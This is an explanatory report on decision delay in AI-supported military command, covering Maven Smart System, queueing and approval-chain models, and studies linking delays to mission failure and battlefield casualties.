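# Decision delay in AI-supported military command: the risk of casualties and mission failure

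## What is decision latency in military command, and where does AI come in?

Decision latency is the time between the first usable information about a situation and an order that someone can carry out. In a military force, one person usually sees the problem, others check it, and someone with the authority approves a response. Soldiers and civilians can die because this process takes too long or because someone acts without waiting for the others. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to gather the information, propose responses and pass orders along.

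The US Army's National Training Center sends units against a mock enemy. In 2023, a battalion of several hundred soldiers was ambushed there in a narrow valley. According to an account distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service, the battalion's fire support team (the soldiers who call for artillery) had already worked out where an enemy would probably wait and planned targets there. The team called for artillery, the shells landed within minutes, and the battalion survived and counterattacked. In another training rotation, a battalion's sergeants had neglected this coordination, and when the attack came, their fire support team had no clear idea how its own side planned to move.

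Suppose nobody had planned the targets in the valley. The team radios a location on the slope, and a distant headquarters must check whether its own soldiers or an allied patrol are nearby and whether anyone lives in the houses there. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's fire support doctrine provides for several such checks. Staff consult a no-strike list of places that forces may not attack and a restricted target list of those they may attack only within set limits. They also "deconflict" the fire, which means keeping shells, aircraft and troops out of each other's way, and they coordinate with the neighboring unit if the shells will land across its boundary. Any of these steps may require a call to somebody who is busy. American and Afghan troops ambushed at Ganjgal, Afghanistan, in 2009 waited for support under similar conditions.

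### Where the time goes

The time from the first shot to the first shell falls into seven stages, and only some of them belong to decision latency.

| Stage | In the valley | Part of decision latency? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Soldiers see muzzle flashes; a drone films the slope | Only after the first usable report |
| Transmission | The fire support team radios a location | Yes |
| Understanding | Staff plot the location and work out who is near it | Yes |
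| Deliberation | Staff compare artillery, helicopters and a withdrawal | Yes |
| Coordination | Staff call the neighboring unit and the air controllers, and wait | Yes |
| Approval | An officer with the authority agrees, and the order goes out | Yes |
| Execution | The gun crew loads and fires; the shells fly | No |

Coordination time is the part of decision latency that people spend passing information, waiting for each other and reaching agreement. It includes the coordination stage, most of the transmission stage, and any wait for the approving officer. In practice the stages overlap, since the staff may have to go back to the map after the neighboring unit answers.

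The soldiers in the valley care about the total time, so a faster gun crew helps them as much as a faster headquarters. Execution time also limits the decision window, the period in which a decision can still change the outcome. If the battalion can hold for ten minutes and the guns need two, the headquarters has eight minutes to decide.

Large headquarters work through the same stages over days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the standard 72-hour US cycle for planning a day of air missions. Planners spend 12 hours turning the commander's guidance into directions and 24 agreeing on a ranked list of targets. Matching weapons, aircraft and crews to the targets takes another 30, partly in parallel, and writing the orders takes 6. In recent practice, staff built much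 of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands struggled to keep their copies identical. A separate process handles targets that appear suddenly, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. One of the two authors saw the cycle repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq and wanted to strike a couple of dozen known targets sooner than the plan allowed.

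Taking the people out does not remove the waiting. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, modeled automatic systems that raise an alarm only when several sensors agree, and asked how old the evidence is at the moment of decision. Suppose *n* sensors each report every *P* seconds, at unrelated moments, and each report takes *d* seconds to arrive. If the rule requires *k* of them, the average age of the evidence is

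*d* + *P* × *k* / (*n* + 1).

If three sensors each take a reading every ten seconds and each reading takes one second to arrive, a rule that accepts any one sensor uses evidence that is 3.5 seconds old on average. A rule that requires all three uses evidence that is 8.5 seconds old on average, because it has to wait for the slowest. In a port surveillance scenario, Monzon Baeza found that the gaps between readings added between 2.4 and 5.2 times as much to the average age of each sensor's evidence as the communication chain did, so even a network with no delay would have left most of that age in place. The age of evidence differs slightly from decision latency, since it includes time before the first report arrives and leaves out delays caused by people disagreeing or being away. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that faster links alone will produce fast decisions.

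### Two models of the process

Officers often describe this process with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed in the 1970s. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996), a manual on command and control that is still current, a force observes its own state and the enemy's, then orients by working out what the observations mean. It then decides what to do and acts, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. Decision latency begins partway through "observe" and ends early in "act", which includes sending the order.

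The U.S. Marine Corps teaches that the side that completes its decision loop faster gains an advantage that grows with every cycle. It also notes that when there are several decision makers, each has a loop, and these loops run at different speeds. A captain under fire may complete many loops while a headquarters completes one, so the headquarters' answer fits a situation that has passed. Speed also does not guarantee accuracy, since a staff that has misread the map can still complete the loop very quickly.

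For strikes on particular targets, air forces use a longer sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting a possible target, fixing means establishing where it is, and tracking means following it. Targeting means choosing the weapon and getting approval to use it, engaging means firing, and assessing means checking what the strike did. The sequence began as a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, who said in October 1996 that it would become possible early in the next century to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

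Most decision latency lies between "fix" and "target", and so does much of the protection against error. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy holds that forces acquire positive identification in the "fix" step when they strike targets that emerge during operations. A force that hurries through that step spends less time checking whether it has the right target.

### What an AI decision support system does

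Decision support systems, software that processes data to help people decide, date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Early versions relied on intricate decision trees. Current systems learn patterns from large volumes of data and produce recommendations. A military AI decision support system uses AI to gather information, describe the situation and propose courses of action, which are plans for dealing with a military problem.

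Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define these systems by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. They fit onto the stages above fairly well.

Ingesting and generating information mainly shorten the time needed to understand a situation. The software takes in sensor reports, imagery, weather, unit positions and chat messages, and keeps them in one constantly updated knowledge base. From this it generates information for a particular job, such as showing an officer who directs artillery the likely threats and the guns best placed to engage them. The "enable" function lets users build their own displays and rearrange the order of work, so a staff might run two checks at the same time instead of one after the other.

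The remaining functions pass information between people and machines. Sharing gives other users the same picture, limited to what each is authorized to see. Interfacing connects the software directly to older systems, so no one has to retype a location and risk getting a digit wrong. The software can also automate the steps that follow a decision, such as writing a fire order in the right format and sending it to the guns.

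The list does not include approval. In the US Army's version, the software sends the fire order after a human approves it, so the system can bring a request to an officer sooner without making the officer judge it any faster.

### Maven Smart System and the claim of 20 against 2,000

The best-known American example is Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the data company Palantir is the main contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), computer-vision models look for possible targets in live drone and satellite video and mark them with yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one of these targets and compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders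 the strike and watches its effects without leaving the screen.

Much of the time this saves was spent on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. That is a recollection rather than a measurement, but it agrees with other accounts. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief put the number of systems Maven has replaced at "six, eight, ten".

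The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Between those dates, the United States fought Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, in which Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

The most often cited figure comes from an older CSET report, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the report, the corps used Maven and roughly 20 people to match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

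This claim is impressive but narrower than it sounds. The corps achieved the result in exercises, against practice targets. The report is based on anonymous interviews, documents and a visit to one exercise, and it gives no measure of the "performance" that the corps matched. The figure of a hundredth of the old cell's staff shows a reduction in staffing. The smaller cell may well save time too, since 20 people have fewer colleagues to wait for, but the figure doesn't establish that.

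Neither the staffing figure nor the number of targets struck shows that any lives were saved. The direct evidence on deaths is thin and, so far, discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose after the technology arrived. Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also reports no evidence of more accurate targeting. The timing of the rise does not show that Maven caused it.

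The Army's ambitions might also leave little time for judgment. Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped firing units using Maven could make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If 20 people split these decisions evenly, with one person handling each decision, they would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

### Late decisions and wrong decisions

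A mission fails when a force does not achieve its purpose in time for it to matter. For example, a convoy never arrives, or an enemy missile launcher fires before the force sent to destroy it can strike. Mission failure is separate from casualties, since a battalion can take a hill with heavy losses, and a rescue party can return unharmed without the people it was sent to rescue.

Both delay and error can kill a force's own troops, its allies or civilians. Shabibi includes the case of a US strike in Somalia that killed up to 22 members of friendly forces in September 2016, before Project Maven existed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list two other mistakes, the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. They point out that such mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures.

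So a decision can fail by being late or by being wrong. Each minute of delay adds expected harm, such as more soldiers hit in the valley while the headquarters makes its calls. Acting on a wrong judgment also carries expected harm, such as shelling the allied patrol. One more call makes shelling the patrol less likely, but makes it more likely that soldiers are hit in the meantime. The U.S. Marine Corps calls this the "basic dilemma" of command: a commander can nearly always reduce uncertainty by learning more, but learning more takes time.

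Small units face the same choice. According to the U.S. Army's *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2007), a manual since replaced, leaders control their subordinates' fire most surely by keeping the authority to fire to themselves. This helps prevent fratricide, the killing of one's own side, but it also means that a squad must ask permission before firing at an enemy in front of it.

Faster decisions often bring more errors, but not always. The battalion in the valley got its artillery quickly because its fire support team had done much of the thinking before the ambush, when there was more time. An accurate shared map can save a phone call and also prevent a mistake. Delay can even cause errors, because information goes out of date. The slope that was empty when the staff checked it may have a family on it by the time the shells land.

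Waiting does not always reduce uncertainty. No sensor or software can determine what an enemy commander will do next, and researchers at CSET include this among the uncertainties that AI decision support cannot remove. They also warn that organizations may make the opposite mistake and decide hastily, or with too few people, because they overestimate what their AI can do. To judge whether another ten minutes would help, a headquarters has to know whether its uncertainty is the kind that more information can reduce.

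## Why does a decision take longer when several people must agree?

When several people must agree, a decision takes the time each person spends working on it, plus the time it spends waiting for each of them. The waiting is easy to underestimate. Soldiers may wait well over an hour for an officer to handle a request that takes only seven minutes of work, because other requests arrived first.

### How a request loses time

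Much of the delay comes from handing work from one person to the next. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes present command practice as a linear sequence of many steps. The US Army's full planning procedure has seven steps, from receiving a mission to sending out the orders. Each person in such a sequence waits for the previous person to finish, so one slow step delays everyone after it.

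A single required check can take longer than the time available to decide. Johnston, Paris and Smith give an example from naval air defense in the Persian Gulf in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. The rules required a ship's team to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. The Gulf is so narrow that a hostile aircraft would often be close enough to fire before it left that airspace.

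The next person in the chain may also be busy. When they turn to the request, they first have to rebuild their situation awareness, which means seeing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An officer who has spent ten minutes on a helicopter evacuation can't judge the slope in the valley until they have found it on the map and learned who is near it.

Communication also takes time. Staff repeat a location, read it back, put it on a slide and explain it again to the next shift. McDowell and colleagues argue that armies developed such habits so that people under stress, at every level, would understand the situation and trust each other. They warn that new technology often replaces the habits that keep a force working together. People also leave things out. Johnston and colleagues cite research on naval teams whose members told each other their plans but could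 be slow to report carrying them out, which leaves a colleague to ask or guess.

A decision also takes longer when people disagree. If one staff officer thinks figures on a slope are the enemy and another thinks they are an allied patrol, the two officers can look for more evidence, argue it out, or refer the question to a higher headquarters. The person who receives it there has more authority, but hasn't been following the fight and has other decisions waiting.

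### Three ways to wait for one person

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured several of these delays in people who each supervised four simulated drones. They started from an older formula for "fan-out" (*FO*), the number of vehicles one person can supervise:

*FO* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can do without attention, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to put it right. The formula assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time it spends waiting:

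*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1, where *WT* = Σ*WTQ* + Σ*WTSA*

*WTQ* is the time a vehicle waits in the queue while the operator is busy with another vehicle. *WTSA* is the time lost to poor situation awareness, when a vehicle needs help and the operator hasn't noticed. The sums cover every occurrence of either wait. *IT* already includes the time a vehicle waits while the operator works on its problem.

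Suppose a drone can fly for nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of an operator's attention. The older formula gives a limit of ten drones per operator. If each drone also waits two minutes before the operator gets to it, the limit falls to four.

Twelve people took part in the experiment, nine of them active-duty officers or members of the officer training corps. Each ran two 30-minute missions against enemy air defenses, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with thirteen. They worked with one of four versions of decision support, ranging from a table of text to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds. Averaged over the sessions, drones waited 81.5 seconds while the operator worked on their problem, 35.0 seconds in the queue, and 263.7 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Including these waits in the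 formula reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the version.

Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is unreliable. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller report on the same experiment, attributes 63 percent of all waiting in the calmer missions and 72 percent in the busier ones to unnoticed problems. The queue's share rose from 5 to 11 percent. Missions with more unnoticed waiting also scored far worse (a correlation of −0.89).

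That correlation probably overstates the effect, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting. The researchers also counted a wait as lost awareness whenever it didn't fit the other two categories, so the 263.7 seconds may include some confusion about what to do next. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate the time operators spent reorienting themselves, because their software recorded which drone an operator had selected but not when the operator understood its problem.

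Soldiers who ask a headquarters for artillery may wait for the same three reasons: an officer is working on their request, the officer is working on someone else's, or their request is sitting unread. Helping the officer work faster does little to shorten the time a request sits unread.

### What a queue does to a busy desk

The drone operators had only four vehicles to look after, which kept their queues short. A headquarters desk may receive a steady stream of requests, and waiting in the queue can then become the largest delay.

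Imagine one officer who answers requests for artillery in order of arrival. The requests come at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of 8 an hour. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most requests take less than the average and a few take much longer. Nobody gives up, and the desk has been open long enough for the averages to settle. The average time from arrival to answer is then

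*W* = *s* / (1 − *λs*)

where *s* is the average handling time and *λ* is the arrival rate. The product *λs* is the share of the time that the officer is busy.

If a request takes 6 minutes to handle on average, the officer is busy 80 percent of the time, and the average request takes 30 minutes from arrival to answer. If it takes 7 minutes, the officer is busy 93 percent of the time, and the average time from arrival to answer rises to 105 minutes. One more minute of work, perhaps a single extra phone call, therefore adds 75 minutes to the average wait for an answer. At 7.5 minutes, requests arrive as fast as the officer can handle them, and the line grows without limit.

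A real desk differs from this simplified one in several ways. The formula gives a long-run average, and an ambush may be over before the queue reaches it. A sensible officer will also take the most urgent request first, which shortens the wait for troops under fire but lengthens it for everyone else. However, requests in battle tend to come in bunches, which makes queues longer than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the officer works as well when busy 93 percent of the time as when busy 50 percent, but Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time.

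Adding a second officer can nearly eliminate this queue or double it, depending on whether one or both must approve each request. If both officers average 7 minutes per request and either may answer, the average time from arrival to answer drops from 105 minutes to about 9. If both must approve every request, one after the other, and their handling times are independent, the average rises to 210 minutes. Each officer then has to handle all 8 requests an hour instead of half of them, so each has a queue as long as the original one.

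### Approvals in sequence and in parallel

Even without a queue, the delay depends on whether officers review a request one after another or at the same time. Two approvals that average 5 minutes each take 10 minutes on average in sequence. If the staff send the request to both officers at once, they wait only for the slower answer. When the two times are independent and exponentially distributed, this takes 7.5 minutes on average, because the first answer arrives after 2.5 minutes and the second takes another 5.

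Asking two officers in parallel takes 7.5 minutes on average, a quarter less than the 10 minutes needed to ask them in sequence. It would take only 5 minutes if each officer always answered in exactly 5, but response times vary, which adds the other 2.5. With four approvers, the average is about 10.4 minutes in parallel and 20 in sequence. A headquarters that already asks in parallel therefore has more to gain from preventing the occasional very slow answer than from making the typical answer a few seconds faster.

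Some checks can't run in parallel. For example, a lawyer can't assess a weapon's effects until someone has chosen the weapon. Parallel approval also makes the second officer review requests that the first would have refused. If both officers are already busy, this extra work lengthens their queues.

### Referral to a higher headquarters

In the drone experiment, operators could ask a simulated superior to postpone the time set for a strike, which is a small version of referring a decision upward. The answer always came within five seconds. A request sent 15 minutes before the deadline almost always succeeded, while one sent at the deadline never did.

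Some drone operators had decision support that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested schedule changes. Mitchell and colleagues found that these operators requested the most postponements. They often kept asking until the last possible moment while their other drones needed attention, and their group performed worst in the busier missions. The superior's five-second delay did little harm compared with the time the operators lost by repeatedly asking for approval.

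Referral can also feed on itself. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, modeled a headquarters that sends commands to units in the field. A wrong command causes problems, and the units come back with more questions. If new orders arrive at a rate *u*, a fraction *f* of the headquarters' commands are wrong, and each wrong command brings back *K* further requests, the workload settles at

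*x* = *u* / (1 − *Kf*)

With 10 new orders an hour and two further requests for each wrong command, the headquarters has to make 12.5 decisions an hour if 10 percent of commands are wrong. That rises to 50 an hour if 40 percent are wrong. In the model, hurried people make more mistakes, so the share of wrong commands, *f*, rises with the workload and can increase the workload further.

When Hubbard and colleagues simulated a hierarchy with several levels, the error rate stayed nearly flat as the load increased, then rose sharply. Overload also spread, because a struggling unit swamped its superior, who then sent worse orders to the other units under that superior. The model is deliberately simple and uses no data from a real headquarters, and the researchers acknowledge that there is little evidence for a trade-off between speed and accuracy in team decisions. If the model is roughly right,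 a staff that is coping well may have little warning before it stops coping. The researchers' proposed remedies include dropping excess work and giving lower levels more authority.

### Experiments on whole teams

A flat network might decide faster than a hierarchy, because a hierarchy adds handovers. Powley and Nissen (2009), in *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency*, tested this with 136 graduate students, who were military officers and government employees. The students played ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players combine clues to work out who will carry out a fictitious terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when the attack will happen. No player receives enough clues to work this out alone.

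Half of the groups formed a hierarchy with a senior leader, four team leaders and twelve members. Each team worked on one of the four questions and could see only the shared clues about that question. In the other groups, anyone could share anything with anyone. The researchers also varied trust by praising some groups for their ability and openness and warning others to "be wary of moles and free-riders".

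Group structure alone, whether hierarchy or network, made no significant difference to speed. Networks whose players trusted each other were the fastest and most accurate groups, while the other combinations of structure and trust were about equally accurate. When players mistrusted each other, hierarchies were faster than networks. Hierarchies were also faster with mistrust than with trust, a result that Powley and Nissen call controversial and want to see replicated.

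That replication is worth waiting for because the analysis treats the players as 136 separate cases, although they played in eight groups and people in the same group affect each other's results. There were only two groups for each combination of structure and trust, so one unusually good group could account for much of the result. Each player submitted their own answer, so nobody had to reach agreement. The experiment is therefore better evidence on how structure affects the flow of information than on how long people take to settle a dispute.

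The US Navy studied smaller teams in a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The program began after the frigate USS Stark failed to stop an Iraqi missile attack in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner there in 1988. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) analyzed one of the program's experiments, in which six teams of five ran air defense from a simulated warship.

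Two teams received no significant training. Two others were trained to notice signs of stress in their teammates and to adapt, for example by helping an overloaded colleague or offering information before anyone asked for it. The last two had the same training, and their leaders also summarized the situation every three minutes. Every team played one calm and one stressful scenario before the training and another of each after it, while two observers rated them on scales from 1 to 7. The trained teams improved significantly more than the untrained teams, which stayed about the same (*p* = 0.011).

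The training aimed at implicit coordination. As Butchibabu (2016) uses the term, team members anticipate what others need instead of waiting for a request. Several earlier studies linked implicit coordination to better team performance, although they didn't all define it the same way. The leader's summary helps because team members then need to report only what differs from it. According to McDowell and colleagues, the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke was already training officers in the 19th century to predict each other's actions without exchanging messages.

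Green's result is encouraging, but it is based on observers' ratings of two teams per condition, so it doesn't show how many minutes the training saved. Green also found no significant effect of stress on performance, perhaps because the teams coped well or because the stressful scenarios weren't stressful enough. Hoogeboom points out in *Evaluating Stress Manipulations in C2 Training* that trainers still assume a more threatening scenario makes a command team feel more stress and need more coordination.

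### When a second person helps

A second person speeds up work that two people can divide. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search for explosives with simulated robots, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. With six bomb-detecting robots, people working alone found an average of 5 bombs in 20 minutes, and pairs about 7. When the researchers added eight mine-clearing robots and 65 mines, people working alone found 28 of the mines, and pairs about 30.

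With twice the staff, pairs found only two more mines than people working alone, but the task limited what they could achieve. Most of the mines lay near doorways, and the rest were hard to find. The partners also had attention to spare. In the harder task, each of them answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone did, and they reported less time pressure. Pairs found more mines when one partner concentrated on the mines (a correlation of 0.89). Since unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in the drone experiment, that spare attention may matter more than the extra mines. However, the partners never had to agree, because a robot given conflicting commands followed the latest one.

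Requiring a second person to agree is meant to catch errors, but it doesn't always do so. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe how two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an airborne control plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but its controllers confirmed to the fighter pilots that nobody should be flying there. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, and the second pilot supported that identification despite being unsure.

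The controllers had information that would have prevented the attack, and the second pilot had doubts, but the lead pilot heard about neither. Another person in the chain protects against a mistake only if they know or notice something the first person missed and say so.

People who work closely together may be particularly likely to interpret a situation the same way. In a laboratory experiment on problem solving in 16-person networks, the political scientist David Lazer and co-authors found that dense clusters of contacts led people to gather more varied information but come up with less varied theories. An officer who has already heard a colleague's interpretation may likewise find it harder to think of another. This is another reason to ask two approvers in parallel, without showing either the other's answer. But the second officer then has to work out the situation without the first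 officer's notes.

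## How does a delay turn into casualties or a failed mission?

A delay does harm when something gets worse while people wait. A deadline passes, an opportunity disappears, information goes out of date, or people stay under fire longer. A simple formula describes each of these, and the harm added by one more minute differs greatly between them.

### A deadline passes

Sometimes the decision window closes at a fixed moment. If the deadline is *D* minutes away and carrying out the order takes *E* minutes, a decision that takes *t* minutes comes in time only if

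*t* ≤ *D* − *E*

In the valley, this limit was eight minutes. An answer at any point within that time would help the battalion equally, but a later one would be too late.

A headquarters can be fast enough on average and still miss many deadlines. Suppose its decision times average *m* minutes and follow an exponential distribution, like the handling times at the artillery desk. The chance of missing the deadline is then

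e^(−(*D* − *E*) / *m*)

A headquarters that averages five minutes will miss the eight-minute window 20 percent of the time. If it cuts its average to four minutes, it will still miss 14 percent of the time.

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. An Exocet flies at just under the speed of sound, so one launched from 22 nautical miles away arrives in a little over two minutes. The crew had much longer to prepare, because an American radar plane had reported the jet about an hour earlier and the ship's own radar had followed it for several minutes. But Iraqi jets often flew down the Gulf to attack shipping bound for Iran, and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons expected this one to turn away.

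The crew of USS Stark first radioed the jet at about the time it fired on the ship. They learned of the attack when a lookout saw a missile seconds before it hit. The ship's automatic gun for shooting down missiles was still on standby, and the crew did not fire any weapons. They lost time working out what the pilot meant to do. They were already allowed to defend themselves, so they did not have to wait for permission from a distant headquarters. A year later, the crew of USS Vincennes made up their minds too soon.

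### An opportunity disappears

Most opportunities don't come with a known deadline. An enemy rocket crew may drive away in two minutes or stay for half an hour. If an opportunity lasts *L* minutes on average, and is equally likely to end in any minute however long it has already lasted, the chance that it remains after *t* minutes is

e^(−*t* / *L*)

When opportunities last 10 minutes on average, 61 percent remain after 5 minutes and 45 percent after 8. A headquarters that always takes 8 minutes to act would therefore miss more than half of them, even though the average opportunity lasts longer than that.

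Such opportunities disappear fastest in the first minutes of a delay. Of every 100, 9 or 10 disappear in the first minute and about 4 in the ninth. A fast headquarters therefore gains more from each minute it saves than a slow one does. Cutting a ten-minute process to five minutes raises the share of opportunities remaining from 37 to 61 percent. Cutting an hour-long process to half an hour saves six times as many minutes but raises the share only from 0.2 to 5 percent.

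The formula fits some targets badly. If a rocket crew has practiced firing and leaving within four minutes, the deadline for striking it is nearly fixed. A bridge will probably still be there next week, so delaying a strike on it does little harm unless the enemy is about to cross.

### Information goes out of date

If the rocket crew has left, a late strike may only waste a shell. It may also hit whoever has arrived since. Suppose the facts behind a decision change at random, once every *C* minutes on average. A decision that was right when someone last looked has become wrong with probability

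1 − e^(−*a* / *C*)

where *a* is the age of the information when the shells land. Multiplying this by the harm of a wrong strike gives the expected harm from acting on old information. If people come onto the slope in the valley once every two hours on average, the chance that someone has arrived is 4 percent after 5 minutes and 15 percent after 20.

The age of the information is measured from the last look at the slope. A ten-minute legal review of a photograph therefore makes it ten minutes older, while a new look from a drone resets the age to almost zero. A moving target can travel far from where it was last seen even during a short delay. In one minute, a person walking at 5 kilometers an hour covers about 80 meters, and a truck at 40 kilometers an hour covers about 670.

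Pilots who fly a drone by satellite always see a slightly old picture, and their commands also arrive late. Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* measured how this delay affects a dogfight. Twenty-nine experienced fighter pilots each flew 12 simulated duels against a computer-controlled opponent, six starting at high speed and six at low speed. The simulator delayed the response to their controls by up to 1.25 seconds, and the pilots didn't know which delay they had. Scores were based on the pilot's position late in the fight and ranged from −1 for being directly in front of the opponent to 1 for being directly behind it and pointing at it.

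*The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency* (Thirtyacre, 2021), the dissertation behind the article, reports that with the longest delay, average scores fell from 0.539 to 0.133 in the high-speed fights and from 0.659 to 0.189 in the low-speed fights. A quarter-second delay made no significant difference, and pilots often didn't notice it. In a preliminary test with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often flew into the ground.

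Pilots' performance in the high-speed fights did not get significantly worse when the delay rose from half a second to one second, while their performance in the low-speed fights got steadily worse. Thirtyacre's explanation is that a pilot at high speed can hold a steady turn, so the picture from a second ago is still a good guide to what to do now. At low speed the pilot has to keep changing direction, so the same delay harms performance more.

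Satellite links typically take between 0.25 and 1 second each way. Even the fastest therefore has a round trip of half a second, twice the delay that made no difference. The pilots kept a positive average score at 1.25 seconds, but their simulated aircraft could turn much harder than their opponent's. Thirtyacre argues that in an even match the same drop would put the delayed pilot on the defensive, and that the pilot would probably lose the fight.

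Thirtyacre also concludes that a slow link affects a fight much as slow thinking does, and that the two delays add up. That is plausible, but the experiment varied only the delay in the controls. It measured position, not hits or deaths, and it covered delays of about a second, while a headquarters takes minutes or hours to decide. Thirtyacre expects late or jammed sensor data to hamper an AI pilot similarly, but the experiment didn't test that either.

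### People stay exposed

Troops under fire can suffer casualties in any minute, so they have no safe period before a deadline. If *N* people are exposed and each has a chance *h* of being hit in any given minute, the expected number of casualties during a delay of *t* minutes is about

*N* × *h* × *t*

If 60 people each have a 0.5% chance per minute of becoming a casualty, a ten-minute delay leads to about three casualties on average. Each further minute adds an expected 0.3 casualties for as long as the danger stays the same.

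The danger often grows, though. Attackers who meet no artillery can move closer and work their way around the sides, while the defenders run low on ammunition. If casualties begin at a rate of *r* a minute and that rate rises by *g* every minute, the expected total is

*r* × *t* + *g* × *t*² / 2

If a unit takes 0.3 casualties a minute at first and the rate rises by 0.03 every minute, it will have taken 4.5 casualties after ten minutes and 12 after twenty, 7.5 of them in the second ten minutes. The rate can also fall, since soldiers who find good cover may be safer after ten minutes than after one.

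### Evacuating the wounded

A wounded soldier may keep bleeding until a surgeon intervenes, so a delay in evacuation can kill even after the shooting ends. Evacuation delays are also the best measured delays in war, because armies record when someone asked for a helicopter and when the patient arrived.

In June 2009, US Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that helicopters bring critically injured troops to a treatment facility within 60 minutes of the call. The earlier goal had been two hours (Medical Xpress, 2015). The article describes a study by Russ Kotwal and other researchers, who compared 21,089 US casualties in Afghanistan from before and after the order. Among the 4,542 with detailed records, the median transport time fell from 90 to 43 minutes, and the share who arrived within an hour rose from 25 to 75 percent.

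The case fatality rate, the share of casualties who died, fell from 13.7 to 7.6 percent. All of the improvement came before casualties reached treatment, which is where any benefit from faster transport should appear. Excluding people with minor wounds, the share who died before reaching a treatment facility fell from 16.0 to 9.9 percent, while the share who died after reaching one stayed at about 4 percent. The researchers compared the actual death rate with the one they had projected and estimated that 359 lives were saved.

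That figure may include the effects of improvements other than the helicopters. Later in the war, for example, medics gave more blood transfusions and surgeons worked closer to the fighting. Among critically injured people, 25.7 percent of those transported within an hour died before reaching treatment, compared with 30.2 percent of those who took longer. The difference is real but much smaller than the fall in the overall death rate suggests.

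*Reexamination of a Battlefield Trauma Golden Hour Policy*, published in 2018, tested several rival explanations on the same 4,542 casualties. Gradual improvement over time had no significant effect. Among the critically injured, the odds of dying before treatment were 39 percent lower with transport within an hour, 33 percent lower with initial treatment by a forward surgical team, and 83 percent lower with a needed blood transfusion. The transfusion figure may be too favorable, since a casualty has to live long enough to receive blood. In a simulation where transport times never improved, 135 more people died before reaching treatment (95 percent confidence interval, 105 to 164).

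A 2019 analysis of 56,763 US casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq found an even smaller role for transport. It estimated that 3,672 more people would have died if care had not improved over the two wars. It linked 873 of these avoided deaths to transfusions, 474 to tourniquets and 275 (7.5 percent) to faster transport. More than half were not linked to any of the three.

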